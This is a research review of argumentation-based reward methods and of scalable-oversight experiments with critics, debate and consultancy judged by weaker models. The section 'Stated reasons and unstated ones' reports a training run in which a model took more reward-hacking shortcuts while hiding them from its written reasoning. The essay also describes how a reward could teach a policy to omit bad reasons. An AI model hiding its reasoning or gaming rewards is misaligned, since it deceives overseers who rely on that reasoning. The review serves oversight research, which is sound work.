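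Training agents with argumentation semantics predates preference training for language models. A survey by Antonio Rago and colleagues, *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), describes a 2012 method for simulated robot football. Experts supplied knowledge about tactics, which became arguments in a value-based framework. A program computed the preferred extensions and used the arguments in them to assign extra reward to the agent's actions. The extra reward was therefore based on reasons, but people had to write those reasons in advance for one game. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) builds frameworks for agents that have to follow norms, and includes arguments that appear only when a fact is absent. Argument d in the antibiotics case ("no symptom suggests a bacterial infection") is of this kind.

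### Paths through a maze

The earliest close attempt to combine a semantics with human preferences is by Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*. Their agent moves around a square maze in search of a goal. The method has six steps:

1. An untrained policy wanders through the maze and produces trajectories, which are records of where it was at each moment.
2. Each trajectory becomes an argument. Two trajectories attack each other if they are ever far enough apart.
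3. A person watches pairs of trajectories that attack each other and picks the better one.
4. Preferred semantics sorts the trajectories into groups, and the picks put the groups in order. A program extends this order to single trajectories, including pairs that nobody compared.
5. A reward model learns to predict the extended set of preferences, using the same formula as ordinary preference training.
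6. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward.

Ward and colleagues generated 100 trajectories of 20 positions each in a maze one unit wide, and set the distance threshold for an attack at 0.2. This gave 8,230 attacks. Attacks are mutual, so these connect 4,115 of the 4,950 possible pairs of trajectories. From 100 human picks, step 4 produced a preference for each of the 4,115 connected pairs.

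The semantics adds little in step 4. When every attack is mutual, each trajectory attacks its own attackers back, so any conflict-free set is admissible. The preferred extensions are then the groups of trajectories that stay within 0.2 of each other throughout and to which no other trajectory can be added. Reinstatement never affects the result, and a clustering program could find the same groups without Dung's definitions.

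One group ranks above another if its members won more of the picks between the two. These majorities can also form a cycle, in which case the sorting procedure still produces an order, but the order depends on which groups it happens to compare.

The table compares ordinary preference training with the argumentative version. Accuracy is the share of test preferences that the reward model predicted correctly. Distance is how far from the goal the policy ended after 15 minutes of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The synthetic picks came from the true reward function instead of a person.

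| Picks | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, extended | Distance, ordinary | Distance, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human | 0.798 | 0.847 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 200 human | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 4,115 synthetic | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

With 100 picks, accuracy rose by about five percentage points. With 200 picks it didn't rise, although the policy still ended much closer to the goal. Distance is an unreliable measure because an agent may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall. But it does reveal one clear failure, the policy trained on 100 unextended picks, which learned only to move downwards. Ward and colleagues trained only one reward model of each kind, so these differences could be partly due to luck.

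They also repeated the cycle, using each new policy to generate the trajectories for the next round and making fresh picks each time. The extended version ended at a distance of 0.97, the same as the policy that only moved downwards, while the ordinary version ended at 0.76. This failure is a bad sign because training on a language model's own fresh answers is closer to the repeated cycle than to training on a fixed set of 100 trajectories.

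The method's "arguments" are trajectories and its "attacks" come from the distance between them, so nobody gives reasons for their preferences. It applies each pairwise preference to similar trajectories, which is useful when preferences are scarce, but it depends on similar behaviour deserving similar rewards. That assumption often fails for text. "Take the leftover antibiotics" and "Don't take the leftover antibiotics" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording would group them and apply a preference for one to the other.

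### Argumentative language models

A language model can write the arguments that experts once had to supply. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes the standard design, called an argumentative language model. Given a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", the model writes one argument for it and one against it, and sometimes one for and one against each of those arguments. The model's stated confidence in each argument becomes that argument's base score. A gradual semantics, usually DF-QuAD, then computes the strength of the claim. Users can edit the graph, as in the designs that Vasileiou and colleagues describe.

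This design involves no training, so it shows what the graph contributes on its own. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested it on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case or which side of a public debate gained more audience support. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.4% correctly when asked directly. When used as an argumentative language model, it answered 65.7% correctly with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

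Han and colleagues then built a better version. It generates arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, scores arguments and links separately, and sets the claim's base score to a second model's direct estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone, so adding the argument graph produced 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. When the claim started from a neutral 0.5 instead, accuracy was 74.7%, about the same as DeepSeek's without a graph.

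The graph helped most where the second model was unsure. Where that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. A developer who can obtain only a few graphs should therefore use them on pairs the model is unsure about. Labels for such pairs also mattered most in Wu's experiments with reward models.

One comparison does favour a formal rule, DF-QuAD. Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, links, scores and direct estimate, and asked it to decide. The model scored 75.1%, more than three points below the formula, which suggests that DF-QuAD used the information in the graph better than the model did.

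Han and colleagues also tried grounded semantics on web passages retrieved to check a fact. A more credible passage attacked a less credible one that contradicted it, and the researchers showed a language model which passages had survived before it answered. In 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, every passage survived, so the semantics did not separate the passages. On the dataset with the most conflict, marking the survivors without giving credibility scores lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%, while marking them and giving the scores raised it to 80.3%. Han and colleagues call their gains limited.

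### Training through the formula

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained the parts of an argumentative language model on the verdicts it produced. The system labels claims as true, false or uncertain. Its two trainable parts are both based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A generator writes any number of arguments for and against the claim. A base score model then takes the claim, one argument and the side that argument is on, and gives the argument a score between 0 and 1. The claim always starts at 0.5. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength from these scores. The verdict is "false" if the strength is at or below one third, "true" if it is at or above two thirds, and "uncertain" in between.

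Suppose the claim is "antibiotics cure colds", and the generator writes two objections and one supporting anecdote. If the base score model gives the objections 0.6 and 0.5, they combine into an attack of 0.8. If it gives the anecdote 0.6, the claim's final strength is

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4

The verdict is "uncertain", but the claim is false. The training target is therefore 0, and the penalty is the squared error, 0.16.

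Because DF-QuAD is smooth enough, the training algorithm can calculate how much each base score contributed to this error. Raising the anecdote's score by 0.01 would raise the claim's strength by 0.005, while raising the first objection's score by 0.01 would lower it by 0.0025. Training therefore lowers the anecdote's score about twice as much as it raises the first objection's. Once the anecdote's score falls to 0.3, the claim's strength is 0.25 and the verdict is correct. The formula turned one label for the claim into separate corrections for three arguments, without anyone labelling the anecdote as weak. A preference between two answers can't be divided up this way without a similar structure.

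The generator learns by reinforcement. It earns 100 points when the claim's strength falls in the correct range, and fewer the further the strength is from that range. In the example, a strength of 0.4 for a false claim earns 80 points. A generator that wrote no arguments for either side would still earn points, because every claim would stay at 0.5, which earns 100 points when the claim is uncertain and 50 when it is true or false.

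Freedman and colleagues trained the system on 1,000 claims with known labels and tested it on two datasets. The first contains 750 claims divided almost equally among the three labels. The second contains 1,746 claims made in public, most of them false. The score on the second is the average of the accuracies on the three labels, so guessing would score 0.33 on either dataset.

| System | First dataset | Second dataset |
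|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on the labels | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning on the labels | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments, every base score 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Trained generator, untrained scores | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Trained scorer A | 0.677 | 0.460 |
| Trained scorer B | 0.590 | 0.471 |
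| Trained generator with scorer A | 0.668 | 0.458 |
| Trained generator with scorer B | 0.581 | 0.468 |

Scorer A learned from arguments that GPT-5 wrote. Scorer B learned from Qwen's own arguments and was also trained to rank arguments by quality and to score paraphrases alike.

Training the scorer raised accuracy on the first dataset from 0.585 to 0.677 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.712), slightly above the best direct method's 0.659 (0.624 to 0.692). The intervals overlap widely, so the two are roughly tied. On the second dataset, the best argumentative system reached 0.471, below the best direct method's 0.485, and no single scorer was best on both datasets.

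The gains also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the arguments, such as the formula used in training. One scorer, trained on GPT-5's arguments with the extra ranking and paraphrase training, got 0.584 on the first dataset with DF-QuAD and 0.680 when retrained with quadratic energy. That gap is as large as the whole benefit of training scorer A. On the second dataset, the same change made this scorer slightly worse. Freedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Gemma model. The best trained scorers beat untrained argument scoring by 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points but stayed below direct answers on both datasets.

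Training the generator took 11 to 19 hours, compared with under half an hour for a scorer on the same computers. It raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the first dataset and 2 points on the second, much less than training a scorer did. Combining the trained generator with a trained scorer gave slightly worse results than the scorer alone. Freedman and colleagues suggest this happened because the scorer was trained on one style of argument and then used to score another.

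The reinforcement learning method may also be part of the reason. It has the model write several outputs for each prompt, in this case two, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard form of the method divides an output's lead over the average by the spread of the group's scores. With only two outputs, the result is the same whether one beat the other by 1 point or by 100. The graded reward therefore reached the generator as a pairwise preference determined by DF-QuAD.

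### A list of points for and against

All the arguments in this system attach directly to the claim, and none answers another, so DF-QuAD can't reinstate anything. The graph is effectively a weighted list of points for and against, much like a rubric, and it can't match replies to the objections they answer. The results are evidence for computing verdicts from scored reasons, but they don't show what edges between arguments would add.

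In the row with every base score at 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote for each side. A claim with one objection and no supporting argument is judged false. A claim with two objections and one supporting argument is judged uncertain, and once a claim has two supporting arguments, no number of objections can lower its score to one third. Counting alone still scored 55.5% on the first dataset. A model tends to write more arguments for the answer it would give anyway, so the count is partly an indirect measure of that answer.

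Trained scores may also fail to measure argument quality. The base score model sees the claim as well as the argument, so it can judge whether the claim is true and give high scores to every argument on the winning side, good or bad. Training on verdicts alone rewards it for doing so. Freedman and colleagues tested their scorers on sets of four arguments of known quality, all on the same side. The untrained scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct order. After training on verdicts, the correlation was 0.71 for scorer A, the most accurate scorer on the first dataset, and 0.53 for a scorer trained on Qwen's arguments. Synthetic training data may explain part of the drop, as Freedman and colleagues suggest. The extra ranking training raised the correlation to above 0.92.

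An experiment could test for this shortcut by replacing each argument's text with something irrelevant while keeping the argument on the same side. If the verdicts hardly change, the scorer is evaluating the claim without using the arguments.

Rewarding the generator for correct verdicts creates a related problem. When a claim is false, every convincing argument for it makes the reward harder to earn, so the generator does best by arguing well against the claim and badly or not at all for it, even though a fair summary of the dispute would include the strongest case for the losing side.

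The first dataset may also be easier than it looks, because its true and false claims come from a collection of factual puzzles, while its uncertain ones come from a collection of controversial topics ("The use of robotics in manufacturing leads to better product quality"). A system can partly recognise uncertainty from the kind of claim, which it can't do with the second dataset.

Most importantly, the training labels were the true answers. Preference data matter most when nobody knows the true answers, so this method doesn't replace preferences as it stands. A developer could adapt it by building a graph for each of two answers and adjusting the base scores until the answer a judge picked comes out stronger. The judge's picks would still provide the feedback, and the graph would determine which arguments received credit. Comparing this with an ordinary reward model trained on the same picks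 would test much more of the original proposal.

### A reward for each utterance

Another approach rewards each contribution to a debate according to its position in the graph. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, a 2023 online book by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, describes a version called ArgRank, which applies PageRank to a graph of the utterances in a debate. Each utterance would earn its own reward in reinforcement learning, so a debate with ten utterances would supply ten rewards instead of a single winner. Bricman and colleagues used the idea to train a model called DebateGPT by having it debate itself.

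Bricman later described the preliminary results as poor. The aim had been just to get the ideas running. For the next version, Bricman planned to drop ArgRank, apply established argumentation semantics to an automatically extracted graph, and train on what the winning side wrote.

In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tested a method with a similar ranking step but didn't train a model on it. They had six language models judge the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. When each model ranked the arguments directly, the judges' rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.3 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical). When each model instead scored how strongly every argument attacks every other, and a formula turned those scores into a ranking, the correlation rose to 0.62. More consistent labels would be valuable in training, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The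 resulting scores did not correlate with how convincing people found the arguments, and Misra and colleagues say that their method measures neither persuasion nor truth.

If someone did, the formula would matter. With the published settings and attacks at full strength, an argument's score is

(1 + 0.6 × total strength of its defenders) / (1 + total strength of its attackers)

where a defender is an argument that attacks one of the attackers. On the antibiotics chain, d scores 1, c scores 0.5, b scores 1.07 and the advice a scores 0.63. So b, which someone attacked and someone else defended, ranks above d, which nobody attacked. Adding a second reply to c would raise b to 1.65. A policy rewarded by this formula could gain by inventing a feeble objection to its own point and refuting it several times. DF-QuAD has the opposite fault of penalising an answer that raises an objection and rebuts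 it.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes a different way to reward the quality of reasoning, in which a model with 3 billion parameters is trained on scientific argumentation with four combined rewards. One reward measures consistency, with half its weight on how well the reasoning supports the answer and less on whether the intermediate steps agree. The model surpassed commercial ones on several tasks. However, consistent reasoning can still fail to survive objections. For example, the advice to take leftover antibiotics follows from the premises that the user has an infection and that antibiotics clear up infections.

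### Stated reasons and unstated ones

In the system that Freedman and colleagues built, the verdict always follows from the listed arguments, their scores and the formula. They call this procedural faithfulness, and anyone can check it with a calculator. It is an advantage over a model that gives a verdict and then explains it, because correcting an argument always has the proper effect on the result. For example, if a user lowers the score of the anecdote about last winter's pills, the claim that antibiotics cure colds gets weaker.

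But the formula can compute the verdict exactly from the arguments even when those arguments weren't the model's reasons for it. Suppose a model classifies "antibiotics cure colds" as false because it is a common myth, then generates two objections to fit. The formula correctly computes "false" from the objections, yet they had no influence on the model's conclusion. People did something similar in the choice blindness experiments when they praised an answer they hadn't chosen. The formula can't be used to detect this, because it guarantees only that the verdict follows from the arguments and scores it is given.

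Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model states and the reasons it acts on. If the reward depends on stated reasons, the model can increase its reward by acting on better reasons or just by stating better ones, and stating them is often easier. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

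Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the reasoning looked cleaner while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

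An argument graph built from the policy's own reasons would create the same pressure as the penalty in that run, which didn't involve a graph. Suppose a policy recommends the leftover antibiotics and writes in its reasoning that the user seems to want pills. A judge could add this to the graph as an objection to the answer. An objection with a strength of 0.5 would lower the answer's strength from 0.5 to 0.25 under DF-QuAD. If the policy gives the same advice but leaves the sentence out, the answer's strength stays at 0.5. Training would reward the omission whether or not the advice changed.

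A reward that trains a policy to leave out bad reasons makes the graph misleading. It also makes the model's written reasoning less useful to developers, who read it to find out about behaviour that the answers don't reveal. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

A developer can reduce the pressure on the policy to hide its reasoning by having annotators or a separate critic write the arguments in the graph, and only about the finished answer. The policy then gains nothing by hiding its reasoning and has to produce an answer that withstands the objections. However, the graph would no longer show why the policy gave the answer, and the annotators or critic would have to find the faults without the policy's help.

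## Experiments on whether critiques and debates help a judge

A critic that writes objections to a finished answer is useful only if it finds real faults and the judge recognises them. Researchers have tested this with critiques and debates, mostly since 2022, by measuring how often the judge is right. None of these experiments trains the models on the judge's verdict, so the results help show whether arguments make a label more accurate. The experiments almost always leave out the argument graph and the semantics.

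In debate as Irving and colleagues first described it, the judge follows one path through a tree of arguments. Most experiments instead give the judge a single linear transcript. In an update on its debate research, Anthropic (2023) explained that it dropped the tree because a method is less brittle if the judge doesn't have to focus on a single crux, the point that decides the dispute. Suppose the debate over the leftover antibiotics narrows to whether any symptom suggests a bacterial infection. A judge who reads the whole exchange can still consider that the pills may be the wrong drug even for a bacterial infection, which a judge who rules only on the crux would miss.

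The price is length. Anthropic accepted that some questions would become extremely expensive to resolve this way and others perhaps impossible, because the debaters have to put their entire case before the judge. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, take up the limits of such unstructured debate. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't fully check.)

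### Critics that point out faults

Critique is simpler than debate, since one model writes the objections and nobody replies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were harder to criticise.

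McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also invented bugs, but teams of a person and a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

Invented faults would do more damage in an argument graph than they did in these experiments. A person reading a critique can ignore a bug that isn't there, but under Dung's semantics, an invented objection defeats a good answer unless someone replies to the objection, which creates more work for whoever defends the answer.

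A critic can also help by showing people where to look. *ACT as Human* (2025) tests this on questions about medical images, of which GPT-4o labelled 69.9% correctly. People could check only 30.15% of the labels, the same share that was wrong. Checking labels at random raised accuracy to 78.9%, while checking those that a critic model considered most doubtful raised it to between 85.7% and 87.9%, depending on the critic. This implies that the critics directed people to between 53% and 60% of the errors. GPT-4o criticised its own labels about as well as other models did, so a developer may not need a separate critic to choose which labels people check.

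In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model critique a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. They measured the quality of the revised answers instead of a judge's accuracy. The stronger model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions.

Much of the larger gain may have come simply from revising. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model still reached 68.3% on the instruction test. These bad critiques did more harm on the science questions. Given 16 attempts at each question, the model found the right answer at least once on 83.3% of them with bad critiques, 83.8% with no critique and 90.4% with ordinary critiques.

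### What debate has to beat

Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a stand-in for ordinary preference training, where a policy makes the best case it can for its own answer. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it believes.

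The choice between open and assigned consultancy can decide how well debate compares. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and the judge always trusts it. The judge then scores 75% under open consultancy but only 50% under assigned consultancy, because the experimenter makes the model argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. Debate looks much better against the assigned version, although few models are wrong half the time in normal use. But the assigned version shows what happens when a capable model tries to mislead. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the 2023 experiment with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

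Open consultancy is hard to beat because trusting the model is already a good strategy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. People could achieve this result, which had looked like successful oversight, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. If someone knows the answer to 40% of two-choice questions and the model is right on 70% of the others, this strategy scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% without the person catching any of the model's mistakes. Guessing on the others would score 70%.

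The transcripts fit this explanation. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who sent none did best. Harder questions probably also prompted longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5 on difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it scored 69%, significantly worse, and people who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%. Reading both sides may have kept people from abandoning correct answers, but they still didn't catch enough of the model's errors to beat it.

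### When the judge can't see the evidence

The early debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 words. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for two competing answers, quotations from the story, and a short time to look at the story itself. The arguments did not make people more accurate, and a second turn of argument did not help in a follow-up.

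Later experiments hid the story from the judge entirely. Michael and colleagues hired competitive student debaters, who could support their claims with certified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after an assigned consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael highlights Khan and colleagues' finding that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

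*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate still beat assigned consultancy, but it clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see the evidence.

Hidden evidence favours debate because the debaters can quote what the judge can't see. Suppose the judge in the antibiotics case can't see the patient's record, which contains a negative test for bacteria. A consultant arguing for the pills will leave the test out. In a debate, the opponent quotes it, a program confirms that the quotation is genuine, and the judge needs no medical skill to see that it matters. If the judge already has the whole record, quoting it adds nothing. The judge still has to work out what the record implies, and both debaters can offer plausible reasoning about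 that.

*Inference only debate experiments using math problems* describes this as the difference between an information gap and a reasoning gap. Someone judging a chatbot's answer can usually see the full answer but lacks the time or expertise to check it. That is mainly a reasoning gap, so the impressive results with hidden stories are a poor guide to feedback on such answers.

### Code, puzzles and maths in full view

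Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with a judge that is weaker at reasoning than the debaters. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a program can check. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer explains its solution without a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a revised post updated in June 2026, adds maths problems.

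The judge's score was its macro-F1 over correct and incorrect solutions, because plain accuracy rewards a judge for accepting every solution. If 61% of the proposer's solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
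| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
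| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no difference for gpt-oss and the weaker Qwen pair. The gain for the stronger Qwen pair depends on the wording of the prompt. With simpler instructions, its judge did better under consultancy than it had with the original ones, and debate's lead on code shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. Running two independent consultants did not eliminate debate's lead on code, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

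In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Approving a wrong solution is the better error to remove from a training signal because it teaches the policy to repeat the mistake, whereas rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

In the maths rows, the comparison with consultancy overstates how much debate helps the judge. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by 6 points, but a judge that saw only the solution did just as well as one that read the debate. Consultancy had made the judge worse by persuading it to agree, and debate avoided that harm. The same explanation accounts for about 11 of the 15.5 points by which debate beats consultancy for the stronger Qwen pair. On code and puzzles, the three successful pairings gained 15 to 19 points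 over a judge that saw only the solution.

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael pointed out that the scoring itself might favour debate, because a judge can get a higher macro-F1 by giving balanced verdicts, even if they are random. On an even mix of right and wrong solutions, a judge that says "correct" at random half the time scores 0.50, while one that says it at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect accounted for about one point of a 14-point gap for the stronger Qwen pair on code. Plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points for each of the puzzle pairings and 7.6 for Qwen on code.

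### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's points as claims to check. Neither condition held for gpt-oss or the weaker Qwen pair on code. Their critics were no better than their judges, to within a point.

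The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked anything. For the three successful pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 91% to 100% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had written. There were only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together, so the data can't show which condition matters more or whether both simply reflect stronger models.

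In the June update, Elasky and colleagues say they now think much of the improvement comes from the critic being a better classifier and the judge accepting its opinion uncritically. On code, the stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because critics tend to be wrong on problems that the judge would also find harder. The critic and judge also come from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots.

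The update also proposes that judges below a certain level of ability, which varies by type of task, summarise arguments instead of checking them. Even when weak judges did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes. An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako fits this account. Debate gave no meaningful gain with the smaller models they used (GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B).

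If the judge copies the critic, a developer could use the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the label and discard its reasons. But if the judge checks the reasons, they are worth keeping, and an argument graph might make them easier to check. Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by showing some judges only the critic's one-word opinion and others its full argument.

Rebuttals made almost no difference to judges' verdicts. In the successful pairings on code and puzzles, judges who read the full debate gave the same verdict as judges who read only the critic's opening in 94% to 99% of cases. This seems to weaken the case for argument graphs, because a graph without replies is little more than a list of objections.

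But this critic could agree with the proposer, and it reasoned about the solution before taking a side. It had probably already considered the replies to its objections and dropped the ones that failed. A critic that had to object to every solution would raise more bad points, and the replies would then matter more. Michael made the related criticism that a debate in which the critic may agree is closer to grading than to a contest. Such a debate doesn't show what happens when a debater wants to deceive.

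Reliable answers are also scarce. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several problem sets because the labels were often wrong or the models already solved nearly every problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that tests of critique and debate benefit from long, expert-verified solutions, both correct and flawed. Such solutions are hardest to collect for advice and judgement calls, where developers rely most on preference data.

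### Judges who already have an opinion

Human judges come to a debate with existing beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people who knew little about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

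Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant assigned to one side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but more than half of it only brought accuracy up to the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be luck in groups of roughly 90 and 80 people.

Confident judgments were more likely to be correct. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could keep only the high-confidence labels, but that would mean discarding almost three quarters of all the labels.

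AI judges benefited less from the same debates. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more opportunity to mislead them than to inform them. For the same reason, these results and those from people don't give a clean comparison of human and machine judgement.

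Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. When people read the debate and then cast votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion of the debate did not improve accuracy beyond what individuals had gained from reading it. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority switched to a mistaken member's answer. Both results favour collecting separate verdicts and then voting, which is also the safer way to merge several annotators' argument graphs.

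In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 people use the internet to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide them towards facts that would confirm or refute its argument, but this guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. An annotator who builds a graph after seeing the model's answer may similarly find supports for it and stop looking for attacks.

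### Letting the models settle it

A judge who can't follow two experts might do better if the experts first tried to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol. Two models that have given different answers read each other's arguments. At every turn, each model identifies the crux of their disagreement, updates its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weak model, acting as the judge, then reads the transcript and answers.

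In the antibiotics case, the crux would be whether any symptom suggests a bacterial infection. Finding that crux means identifying one disputed attack in the argument graph. Unlike a debater, a model that loses on that point is supposed to revise its answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of models on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that only one model in the pair answered correctly. The table gives accuracy averaged across three question sets and two weak judges.

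| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trust the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random, and worse than letting each model make its case without hearing the other. Disagreement resolution did better than debate overall, but worse than always taking the stronger model's answer. The GLM and Kimi pair was an encouraging exception. Their discussions beat Kimi's own answers by about three points on average, and by more on the science questions, so discussion sometimes corrected even the stronger model.

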